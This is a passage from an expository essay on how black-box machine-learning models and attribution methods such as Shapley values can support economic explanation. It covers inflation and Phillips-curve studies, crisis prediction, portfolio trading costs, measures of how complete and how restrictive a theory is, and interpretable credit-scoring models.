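The measure of expectations is a bigger difficulty. India has no long, continuous survey of expected inflation, so Pratap and colleagues extracted a smooth trend from the inflation series and moved it forward by one quarter. This variable will help a forest predict inflation, whatever households and firms actually expect. Pratap and colleagues cite an American study by Doser and co-authors, who could not reject a linear Phillips curve once they measured expectations properly. Poorly measured expectations can therefore make a linear relationship look curved.

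Pratap and colleagues also ran a Shapley regression. The coefficient on expected inflation was 1.03, close to the ideal value of 1, and the output gap was significant with a coefficient of 1.96. But the regression used the whole sample, including quarters the forest was trained on, so it is a weaker test than one on new data. The forest's predictions also depended very little on the output gap, which had a share coefficient of 0.004, against 0.159 for expected inflation.

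The forest's predictions responded differently to positive and negative output gaps, which agrees with an earlier finding by Patra and co-authors that India's Phillips curve is steeper when the gap is high. The thresholds in expected inflation are newer and less certain. Pratap and colleagues repeated their forecasts with other measures of expectations, including one based on internet searches, and the tree models remained competitive. Those tests measured accuracy but did not check whether the thresholds stayed in the same place.

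### Trend inflation and groups of inputs

Trend inflation is the part of inflation that persists after temporary price changes fade. Nobody can observe it directly. Standard models let it drift at random, so they can estimate that the trend rose but not what moved with it. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, instead makes the trend a function of 122 monthly American series, using data from February 1970 to December 2025. A neural network turns the series into one number, $\tau_t$, and the trend $\pi^*_t$ moves slightly towards that number each month:

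$$\pi^*_t = 0.995\,\pi^*_{t-1} + 0.005\,\tau_t.$$

The trend is therefore a weighted sum of past values of $\tau$. Adding up the Shapley values for $\tau$ with the same weights gives each input's contribution to the trend.

Montes-Galdón sorts the 122 series into nine groups, such as employment, housing, and money and credit, and treats each group as one input. Grouping suits macroeconomic data because many series measure nearly the same thing. The employment group has 28 series, and the interest and exchange rate group has 21. Grouping also makes an exact calculation possible, because nine groups have only 512 subsets, compared with about $5 \times 10^{36}$ for 122 separate series.

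The results show why a finer division would be unreliable. Montes-Galdón fitted two network designs, one that uses only the current month's data and one that averages over recent months, giving more weight to those with similar conditions. The table shows how many percentage points each part of the employment group contributed to the rise in trend inflation from January 2019 to its post-pandemic peak. (Montes-Galdón calculated the parts separately, so they don't sum exactly to the group's contribution.)

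| Inputs | Current-month network | Averaging network |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment and benefit claims | −0.26 | +1.39 |
| Payrolls and hours | +1.31 | +1.09 |
| Job vacancies | +1.01 | +0.66 |
| Whole employment group | +2.08 | +2.76 |
| Total rise in the trend | 5.12 | 5.34 |

The contribution from unemployment and claims differs even in sign between the two networks. The contribution from employment as a whole is much more similar, and it is the largest in both.

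The trend in that table was fitted to current inflation. Montes-Galdón also estimated a forward-looking trend, fitted to predict inflation over the next year, and for that trend the contributions of whole groups of inputs differed between the networks. Money and credit contributed 0.66 of the 4.91-point rise in the current-month network and 2.78 of the 5.56-point rise in the averaging network. Neither network forecast significantly better than the other, so Montes-Galdón treats the difference as uncertainty about the model. Grouping helps when correlated inputs are in the same group, but nearly equivalent models can still attribute different amounts to each group.

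The calculation sets absent groups to their median values, which can create unlikely months, such as one with a collapse in employment and normal industrial production. As a check, Montes-Galdón replaced the medians with averages from the 2010s, and no group's contribution to the rise changed by more than 0.52 points. Each estimate averages the results of five networks with different random starting values. In the current-month network, the five results for employment's contribution range from 1.48 to 2.76 points, with an average of 2.08.

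New data changed the explanation far more. Montes-Galdón re-estimated the networks every month from December 2020 to November 2023. The next table compares employment's contribution as estimated in June 2022 with the full-sample estimate for the same period. All figures are changes in the forward-looking trend from January 2019 to June 2022, in percentage points.

| | Data up to June 2022 | Data up to December 2025 |
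|---|---|---|
| Current-month network: rise in the trend | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Contribution of employment | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Averaging network: rise in the trend | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| Contribution of employment | 5.0 | −0.3 |

In June 2022, a central banker using either network would have concluded that persistent inflation had risen by almost nine points, mostly in line with the labour market. Inflation then fell although the labour market stayed tight, and later estimates gave employment less weight. The Shapley values were exact both times, but the explanation of past inflation changed because the model had changed.

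The networks' accuracy doesn't show whether the 122 series were needed. Across 36 forecasts of inflation over the next year, the networks' errors were 15% to 18% smaller than a standard trend model's, but 4% to 7% larger than those of an autoregression that uses only past inflation. The latter difference was not statistically significant.

Both designs found that employment contributed to the current trend, which is reasonable evidence of a pattern in the data. The finding also fits other research on the tight labour market after the pandemic. The group of price series, which includes energy and commodities, added at most 0.7 points to either trend. The trends cover only the persistent part of inflation, so energy prices could still account for much of what households paid. Montes-Galdón stresses that the contributions are not causal effects. Employment, for instance, depends on both how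 many people want to work and how many workers firms want.

### Credit growth and the yield curve before crises

*Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann, Joseph and co-authors, 2020) compared machine-learning models with logistic regression for predicting financial crises, using data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. The machine-learning models mostly predicted crises better on data not used to fit them.

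The most important predictors, as measured by Shapley values, were credit growth and the slope of the yield curve, both domestic and global. The slope is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. A flat or inverted curve was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing quickly.

The explanation partly confirms what economists already knew, that credit booms often precede crises. The interaction between credit booms and low interest rates is newer, and a logistic regression would have missed it unless the researchers had specified it in advance. But crises are rare and tend to hit many countries together, as in 2008, so the data contain far fewer independent episodes than country-year observations. This makes interactions hard to estimate.

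This evidence shows which patterns preceded past crises, but it doesn't show that a government could prevent a crisis by steepening the yield curve. The curve often flattens because a central bank has raised short-term rates, perhaps in response to the same boom that makes a crisis likely.

### Stock returns and trading costs

Research on explained models of stock returns often starts from Gu, Kelly and Xiu's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020). They compared methods for predicting the monthly returns of American stocks, and trees and neural networks did best. The best network accounted for about 0.40% of the variation in individual returns, compared with 0.16% for a regression on three standard characteristics. Even predictions this weak can be profitable for an investor who spreads money over many stocks.

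Gu, Kelly and Xiu measured a predictor's importance by setting it to zero and recording the loss of accuracy. Similar predictors, including recent price trends, liquidity and volatility, ranked highest under all their methods. Financial economists had studied these predictors for years, so the ranking mainly confirmed what they knew. The researchers traced the gain in accuracy over linear methods to interactions between predictors that those methods missed.

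An input that matters to a model doesn't necessarily make money. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) examine importance and profitability separately in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*. They trained gradient-boosted trees and a neural network to choose stock positions from trading signals, and evaluated the portfolios on daily data from 2006 to 2024. The models' objective was the net Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate, after trading costs, divided by its volatility.

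Their method begins with SHAP values for each stock position. It then calculates how a slightly stronger signal would change the portfolio's turnover, returns, volatility and finally its Sharpe ratio. For the average return, the step from gross to net is

$$\text{net contribution} = \text{gross contribution} - c \times \text{contribution to turnover},$$

where $c$ is the cost per unit of turnover, set at 5 basis points (0.05%). Suppose that strengthening a signal raises the average daily return by 0.4 basis points but also raises daily turnover by 10% of the portfolio. The extra trading costs 0.5 basis points, so the signal reduces the net return by 0.1. Liang and colleagues found real cases of this kind. Some short-horizon signals had little influence on the positions but caused a lot of trading.

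The method uses SHAP values to estimate the slope of each position with respect to a signal's strength, but the two can differ in a nonlinear model. Liang and colleagues therefore compared their results with Shapley values calculated directly for the Sharpe ratio. The correlation was about 0.90 for the neural network and 0.76 for the trees. About 10% of the yearly attributions were significant at the 5% level, only twice as many as chance would produce.

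Liang and colleagues then used the attributions to change the portfolios. Before each trading period, they strengthened signals that had previously raised the net Sharpe ratio and weakened signals that had lowered it, without retraining the models. Averaging a signal's attributions over earlier periods raised the neural network's net Sharpe ratio from 0.58 to 0.83. Averaging across the two models as well raised the tree model's ratio from 0.62 to 0.76.

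Much of the neural network's gain came from trading less. Its average daily turnover fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, which saves about 1.7% of the portfolio's value a year at a trading cost of 5 basis points. A rule that slowed all trades equally would also save money and would be a useful benchmark for the attributions. The tree model's turnover hardly changed, and its improvement came mainly from a higher Sharpe ratio before costs.

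This study comes closest to answering a question about an intervention. An investor controls how strongly a signal affects the portfolio, and past prices show what different positions would have earned, as long as the investor's own trades are too small to move prices. But the answer concerns only the portfolio and doesn't show why a signal predicts returns, or whether it will continue to do so once other investors use it.

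### Which new shapes have other data supported?

These explanations mostly confirmed relations that simpler methods had already found, such as the persistence of inflation and the danger of credit booms. This agreement is a useful check on a black box but adds little to economics. The new shapes are more interesting but have weaker support. Neither Agyekum nor Pratap and colleagues tested the shapes they found on another country, and the inverted U that Buckmann and Joseph found for American unemployment comes from a sample with only three recessions.

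The shape best supported by other studies is a Phillips curve that steepens when workers are scarce. In three of Montes-Galdón's four main estimates, the trend responded more than proportionally to the labour market after the pandemic. Benigno and Eggertsson had reported a similar curve for the United States. Buckmann and co-authors found one for Britain in 2025 with boosted trees, after using economic theory to restrict the direction of some effects. In Agyekum's Canadian model, the curve is instead flat at low unemployment. But Agyekum used the unemployment rate alone, while Montes-Galdón's employment group also includes job vacancies, so the two results may not measure the same thing.

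Naghi and co-authors, whose work Montes-Galdón cites, repeated an influential study in which random forests had beaten standard forecasts of American inflation. They confirmed the result, but the forests' advantage was smaller in Canadian data, and the forests forecast American inflation poorly from 2020 to 2022.

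## How else can a black box contribute to an economic explanation?

A black box can be useful to economists even if they never treat its attributions as findings about the economy. They can use its accuracy to see how much a theory leaves unexplained, and examine the cases it predicts better than the theory for hints about what the theory is missing. It can also serve as a benchmark for a simpler model that people can read directly.

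### Measuring how much a theory explains

A theory can predict badly because it misses a pattern or because its inputs don't contain enough information. For example, two people may value the same lottery differently, so no formula that uses only the prizes and probabilities can predict both valuations correctly.

To separate these two sources of error, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory with the best predictions anyone could make from the same inputs. They define the theory's completeness as

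$$\text{completeness} = \frac{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{theory}}}{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{best}}},$$

where $e_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a crude rule, $e_{\text{theory}}$ is the error of the theory with its best-fitting parameters, and $e_{\text{best}}$ is the smallest achievable error. A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the crude rule and 1 if it captures everything predictable.

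Suppose the default rates in the loan example (10%, 30%, 20% and 60%) are the true ones. Predicting 30% for every borrower gives a mean squared error of 2,100. Predicting the true rates still gives an error of 1,750. A theory in which only debt matters would predict 15% for borrowers without high debt and 45% for those with it, with an error of 1,875. Its completeness is therefore $225/350$, or 64%. The theory explains only 11% of the variation in outcomes, but even a perfect model would explain only 17%.

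Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the smallest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts the average outcome in the training data for each exact combination of inputs. They applied it to 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students in Zurich, who all valued the same 50 lotteries.

| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lottery (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
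| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

The lookup table shows that a better formula could reduce prospect theory's error of 67.38 only slightly, at least for these lotteries. To predict much better, economists would need new inputs, such as how each student valued other lotteries.

A lookup table needs many observations of each combination of inputs, and such data are rare outside the laboratory. Few loan applicants, for example, have exactly the same income and debt. In such cases, economists can use a black box's error to estimate the lowest achievable error. If the black box's error is higher than that minimum, the theory will look more complete than it is.

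Liang lists several problems in which economic theories predict nearly as well as black boxes, including predicting the average rate of cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In others, such as valuing lotteries with unknown probabilities, the theories predict much worse. It isn't yet clear what distinguishes the two groups. A theory's completeness can also vary within one problem. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a standard theory of how people play unfamiliar games and found that its completeness was 68% for one large set of games but 97% for games in which one action was clearly the best reply to a random opponent.

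Black boxes can also help economists test one part of a theory. In a study Liang describes, Peterson and co-authors examined choices between lotteries. They kept the structure of expected utility and prospect theory but let neural networks learn how people value money and, for prospect theory, how they weigh probabilities. Prospect theory predicted slightly better. The difference measures how much probability weighting improves accuracy, without assuming a particular formula for it.

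### Why a good fit may prove little

A theory may also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure this by fitting theories to random data. They generate many artificial patterns of behaviour $f$, find the version $f_\theta$ of the theory that comes closest to each, and compare the average error with that of a simple baseline rule:

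$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\min_\theta d(f_\theta, f)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[d(f_{\text{base}}, f)\big]}$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. A score of 0 means the theory can fit every pattern, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline.

For example, suppose two groups have average outcomes between 0 and 1, and a theory requires only that the second group's outcome be higher. Half of all possible pairs of outcomes satisfy the theory. For the other half, the error is the distance to the nearest pair that does. The average error over all pairs is about 0.12, compared with 0.38 for a baseline that always predicts one half for both groups, so the theory's restrictiveness is about 0.3. Now divide the possible pairs into a fine checkerboard, and suppose another theory allows only the black squares. It also fits half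 of the pairs exactly, but the remaining pairs are all close to a black square, so its restrictiveness is only 0.02.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested prospect theory on the 25 Zurich lotteries that involved only gains. They generated artificial valuations at random, requiring only that each lie between a lottery's two prizes and be higher for lotteries with better prizes or better odds. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.28, meaning that it would remove about 72% of the baseline's error on these artificial valuations. It removed 95% of the removable error on the real ones, but much of that success could come from the theory's flexibility.

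This makes the good fit weak evidence that people choose the way prospect theory describes, though it doesn't make the theory false. The theory is more restrictive when lotteries have more possible prizes, scoring 0.57 on a set of three-outcome lotteries and 0.83 on a set of six-outcome ones. A close fit on these lotteries would be stronger evidence.

A rival theory, disappointment aversion, holds that people especially dislike results worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. It was more restrictive, at 0.47, but only 27% complete, which suggests that people's choices don't fit its additional restrictions.

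There is stronger evidence for one simple theory of how people play games. In this theory, people tend to choose the action that would earn the most against a random opponent, and a single parameter sets how consistently they do so. Its restrictiveness was 0.97, meaning it would hardly fit random behaviour, yet it was 73% complete on real play.

Restrictive theories can still perform badly. Fudenberg and colleagues studied how many households took up microfinance in 43 Indian villages after village leaders heard about it. A detailed model of how news spreads through a social network had a restrictiveness of 0.93 but a completeness of 7%. A regression on one measure of how well connected the leaders were had a restrictiveness of 0.98 and a completeness of 26%. With 43 villages these completeness figures are imprecise, but they give no support to the more detailed model.

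The number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility. Prospect theory has only three here, and their effects differ. The parameter for the curvature of the probability weights greatly improved completeness and reduced restrictiveness only slightly. The parameter for the overall height of the weights improved completeness only slightly and greatly reduced restrictiveness.

Restrictiveness also depends on the cases the analyst considers. Fudenberg, Gao and You find in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* that models look more restrictive over a continuous range of cases than over a finite set. Prospect theory's restrictiveness of 0.28 is therefore specific to those 25 lotteries.

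Fitting a theory's parameters to new data doesn't use what economists already know about them. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead draws the parameters from the range of values that earlier studies support, without fitting them to the valuations the theory has to predict. On the Zurich lotteries over gains, expected utility kept 85% of the completeness it has when fitted, prospect theory kept 66%, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. With these parameter ranges, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion.

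That answers part of the objection about flexibility. Prospect theory's formula can fit many patterns, but the parameter values economists already accept give much narrower predictions, which are mostly right. The test isn't fully independent, because the earlier estimates include some from the Zurich experiment. Einsiedler notes, however, that the estimates come from 166 papers and that any one paper has little weight.

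Neither measure tests whether a theory's causal claims are true. A theory that hotels fill up because they raise their prices could be both nearly complete on ordinary hotel records and very restrictive.

### Finding patterns that a theory misses

When a black box predicts much better than a theory, economists can try to find out why. Liang describes how she and Drew Fudenberg did this for games that people were playing for the first time. The leading theory assumed that players choose the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who plays at random, but a machine-learning algorithm predicted their choices better. Fudenberg and Liang studied the payoffs in the games where the algorithm was right and the theory was wrong.

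Fudenberg and Liang saw that the players were avoiding risk. Suppose one action pays $100 against one of the opponent's three moves and nothing against the other two, while another action always pays $30. The first has the higher average payoff, about $33, so the theory predicts that people will choose it. A risk-averse player would take the $30. When they added risk aversion to the theory, it predicted as well as the algorithm, and it continued to predict well in games from later experiments.

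The algorithm contributed by narrowing hundreds of games down to a few informative ones. The researchers recognised risk aversion because economists already had the concept. They could test the new theory directly on people's choices, so they didn't have to trust any account of how the algorithm worked.

Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita used importance measures in a similar way. They studied people repeatedly playing a game in which the best strategy is to mix several actions unpredictably. According to Liang, a well-known theory of how players learn from experience was only about 30% complete. The most important inputs in the machine-learning models suggested that players sorted the actions into two classes. Players who had recently used an action from one class were less likely to choose from that class again. The researchers added variables for recent use of each class, and the extended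 theory then matched the best machine-learning model.

Correlated inputs could have made the importance ranking unreliable. That matters less here than in a study that reports the ranking as its result, because a misleading ranking would probably have led to variables that didn't improve the theory's predictions. The best test would be whether the extended theory also predicts new data well.

### Searching for cases that break a theory

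Existing experiments may not include the cases in which a theory fails. Fudenberg and Liang therefore trained another algorithm to predict how accurate the simple theory of play would be in a given game. They used it to design new games in which the theory should do badly, and asked people to play them. The theory did predict poorly, but the players' choices followed a consistent pattern that a different theory explained better.

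Mullainathan and Rambachan automated the search for anomalies, which are small sets of choices that a theory can't explain together. The best-known anomalies in expected utility theory took economists considerable ingenuity to find. One of them is the common ratio effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, the first preference implies

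$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000).$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

$$0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000),$$

which contradicts the second preference. No utility function can produce both.

As Liang explains, the algorithm proposes examples intended to refute a theory, and the theory is fitted to them as closely as possible. The algorithm changes the lotteries in small steps, looking for changes that barely affect the theory's predictions but strongly affect people's choices. It found the common ratio effect and other known anomalies, as well as some that nobody had documented. In experiments, people violated expected utility theory on the examples it generated.

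The method rediscovers known anomalies, which shows that it can find real ones, and the experiments are direct evidence for the new ones. But each anomaly is only an example, so economists still have to work out which anomalies belong together and what kind of behaviour would produce them.

### Putting a pattern into words

Sometimes a black box relies on a pattern that nobody can describe. Ludwig and Mullainathan encountered this problem when they trained an algorithm on defendants' mugshots to predict whom judges would detain before trial. The face alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. A map of the most important pixels would not have explained what about the faces mattered.

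Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore generated artificial faces and gradually altered each one to raise or lower its predicted chance of detention, while keeping its other features about the same. People looked at the resulting pairs and described the differences. Their descriptions led to the hypothesis that judges were more likely to release well-groomed defendants. The researchers then generated pairs that were equally well groomed but still had different predictions. These led to a second hypothesis, that judges were more likely to release defendants with heavier faces. The researchers also checked both hypotheses against ratings of real mugshots and the judges' actual decisions.

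These checks show that the patterns exist outside the artificial images, but not that better grooming would lead a judge to release the same defendant. Well-groomed defendants may also have steadier homes or better lawyers, which a judge might learn about in court. Researchers could test this by showing judges identical case files with photographs that differ in grooming. Until someone runs such a test, grooming is only a possible explanation of the decisions.

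Language models can do some of the naming. Liang describes a method by Movva and co-authors for finding patterns in large collections of text. The method first represents each text as an embedding, a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then learns to reconstruct each embedding from a few active features. Each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable theme. The researchers select the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. Finally, they give a language model texts in which a feature is strong and texts in which it is weak, and ask it to describe the difference.

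The method found that headlines about surprises get more clicks, and that speeches mentioning illegal immigration are more likely to come from Republicans. Both results are to be expected, but researchers can apply the same procedure to far more text than they could read. The language model's descriptions of the features need checking, because a feature may respond to something that merely accompanies the theme the model names.

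Language models can also suggest ways to test causes. In a study by Han that Liang discusses, they proposed instrumental variables for schooling, which should affect earnings only through schooling. Some were familiar, such as the distance to the nearest college, and others were new, such as campus crime rates. Experts considered the new ones slightly less valid. The familiar ones may have come from the models' training data, so a better test would use a question that economists haven't studied.

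### Using a readable model instead

Rudin argues that many analysts don't need a black box. When the inputs are meaningful columns in a table, such as income and debt, a carefully built readable model often predicts about as well. One reason is that a dataset usually has many models that predict almost equally well. If there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple, so analysts should look for one before trying to explain a complicated model. People who can read a model can also spot and correct errors in the data, which may improve the model's accuracy.

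Explainable boosting machines are one attempt to get the accuracy of boosted trees in a readable form. They are a type of generalised additive model:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The function $g$ sets the scale on which the curves $f_j$ add up. Fitting works like gradient boosting, except that each small tree uses only one input. The algorithm cycles through the inputs, often thousands of times, and changes the predictions only slightly at each step. An input's curve is the sum of its trees. The curves are the model itself, so plotting them involves no approximation.

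Choosing the right scale can remove the need for interactions. In the loan example, the effects of debt and unemployment multiply, so they add up if $g$ is the logarithm: $\log 10 + \log 3 + \log 2 = \log 60$. When no scale works, the analyst can add terms for pairs of inputs and plot each as a coloured map.

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, compared an explainable boosting machine with logistic regression and XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program. They trained the models on LendingClub loans issued up to July 2015, using 87 inputs, and tested them on later loans. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted. The score below is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5.

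| Model | Score with all inputs |
|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.6744 |
| XGBoost | 0.6687 |
| Logistic regression | 0.6653 |

The readable model did slightly better than the black box, which supports Rudin's position. But the researchers didn't tune the models extensively, and a gap of 0.006 is small enough that tuning could reverse it. The dataset is also an easy case for readable models, because even logistic regression was only 0.003 behind XGBoost. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems in which black boxes have a large advantage.

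Schwartz and colleagues used a black box, XGBoost, to choose inputs for a more interpretable model. They ranked the inputs by their SHAP values in XGBoost and trained explainable boosting machines on only the highest-ranked ones. Using more than ten inputs brought no substantial improvement. This way of choosing inputs doesn't require the SHAP ranking to be correct about what drives default, because the researchers could check directly how well the smaller model predicted.

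Readable models can be misread too. A pair term is only a correction to two separate curves, so a reader has to add up all three terms before drawing a conclusion about a borrower. In the loan example, the pair term for borrowers with neither high debt nor unemployment is positive, although their total risk is the lowest. Schwartz and colleagues found a pair term for income and loan size that seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. They considered this contrary to financial logic, but the separate curves showed lower risk for higher incomes and smaller loans. Pair terms also contributed little to their model, since adding nine of them improved one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%.

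Correlated inputs are as much a problem for readable models as for black boxes. If a lender has two identical records of each borrower's debt, the data can't determine how to divide the effect between them. An explainable boosting machine would give each record about half, because it adjusts them in turn, in small steps. If each step corrects 1% of the remaining error, the shares are about 50.3% and 49.7%. This division is stable and easy to read, but it comes from the fitting procedure. If only one of the records had influenced the lender's past decisions, the model's curves would not show which.

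The loans show a milder version of this ambiguity. Credit score ranked first in logistic regression and XGBoost, but loan amount ranked first in the explainable boosting machine. Schwartz and colleagues measured importance differently in each model, which may explain part of the disagreement.

A readable curve is also no more causal than a SHAP plot. The rule that classed asthma patients as low-risk was easy to read, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see that it was dangerous. A readable curve of hotel occupancy against price would be equally misleading. With good controls, a manager would learn more about the effect of a price increase from double machine learning, although nobody reads the black boxes it uses.
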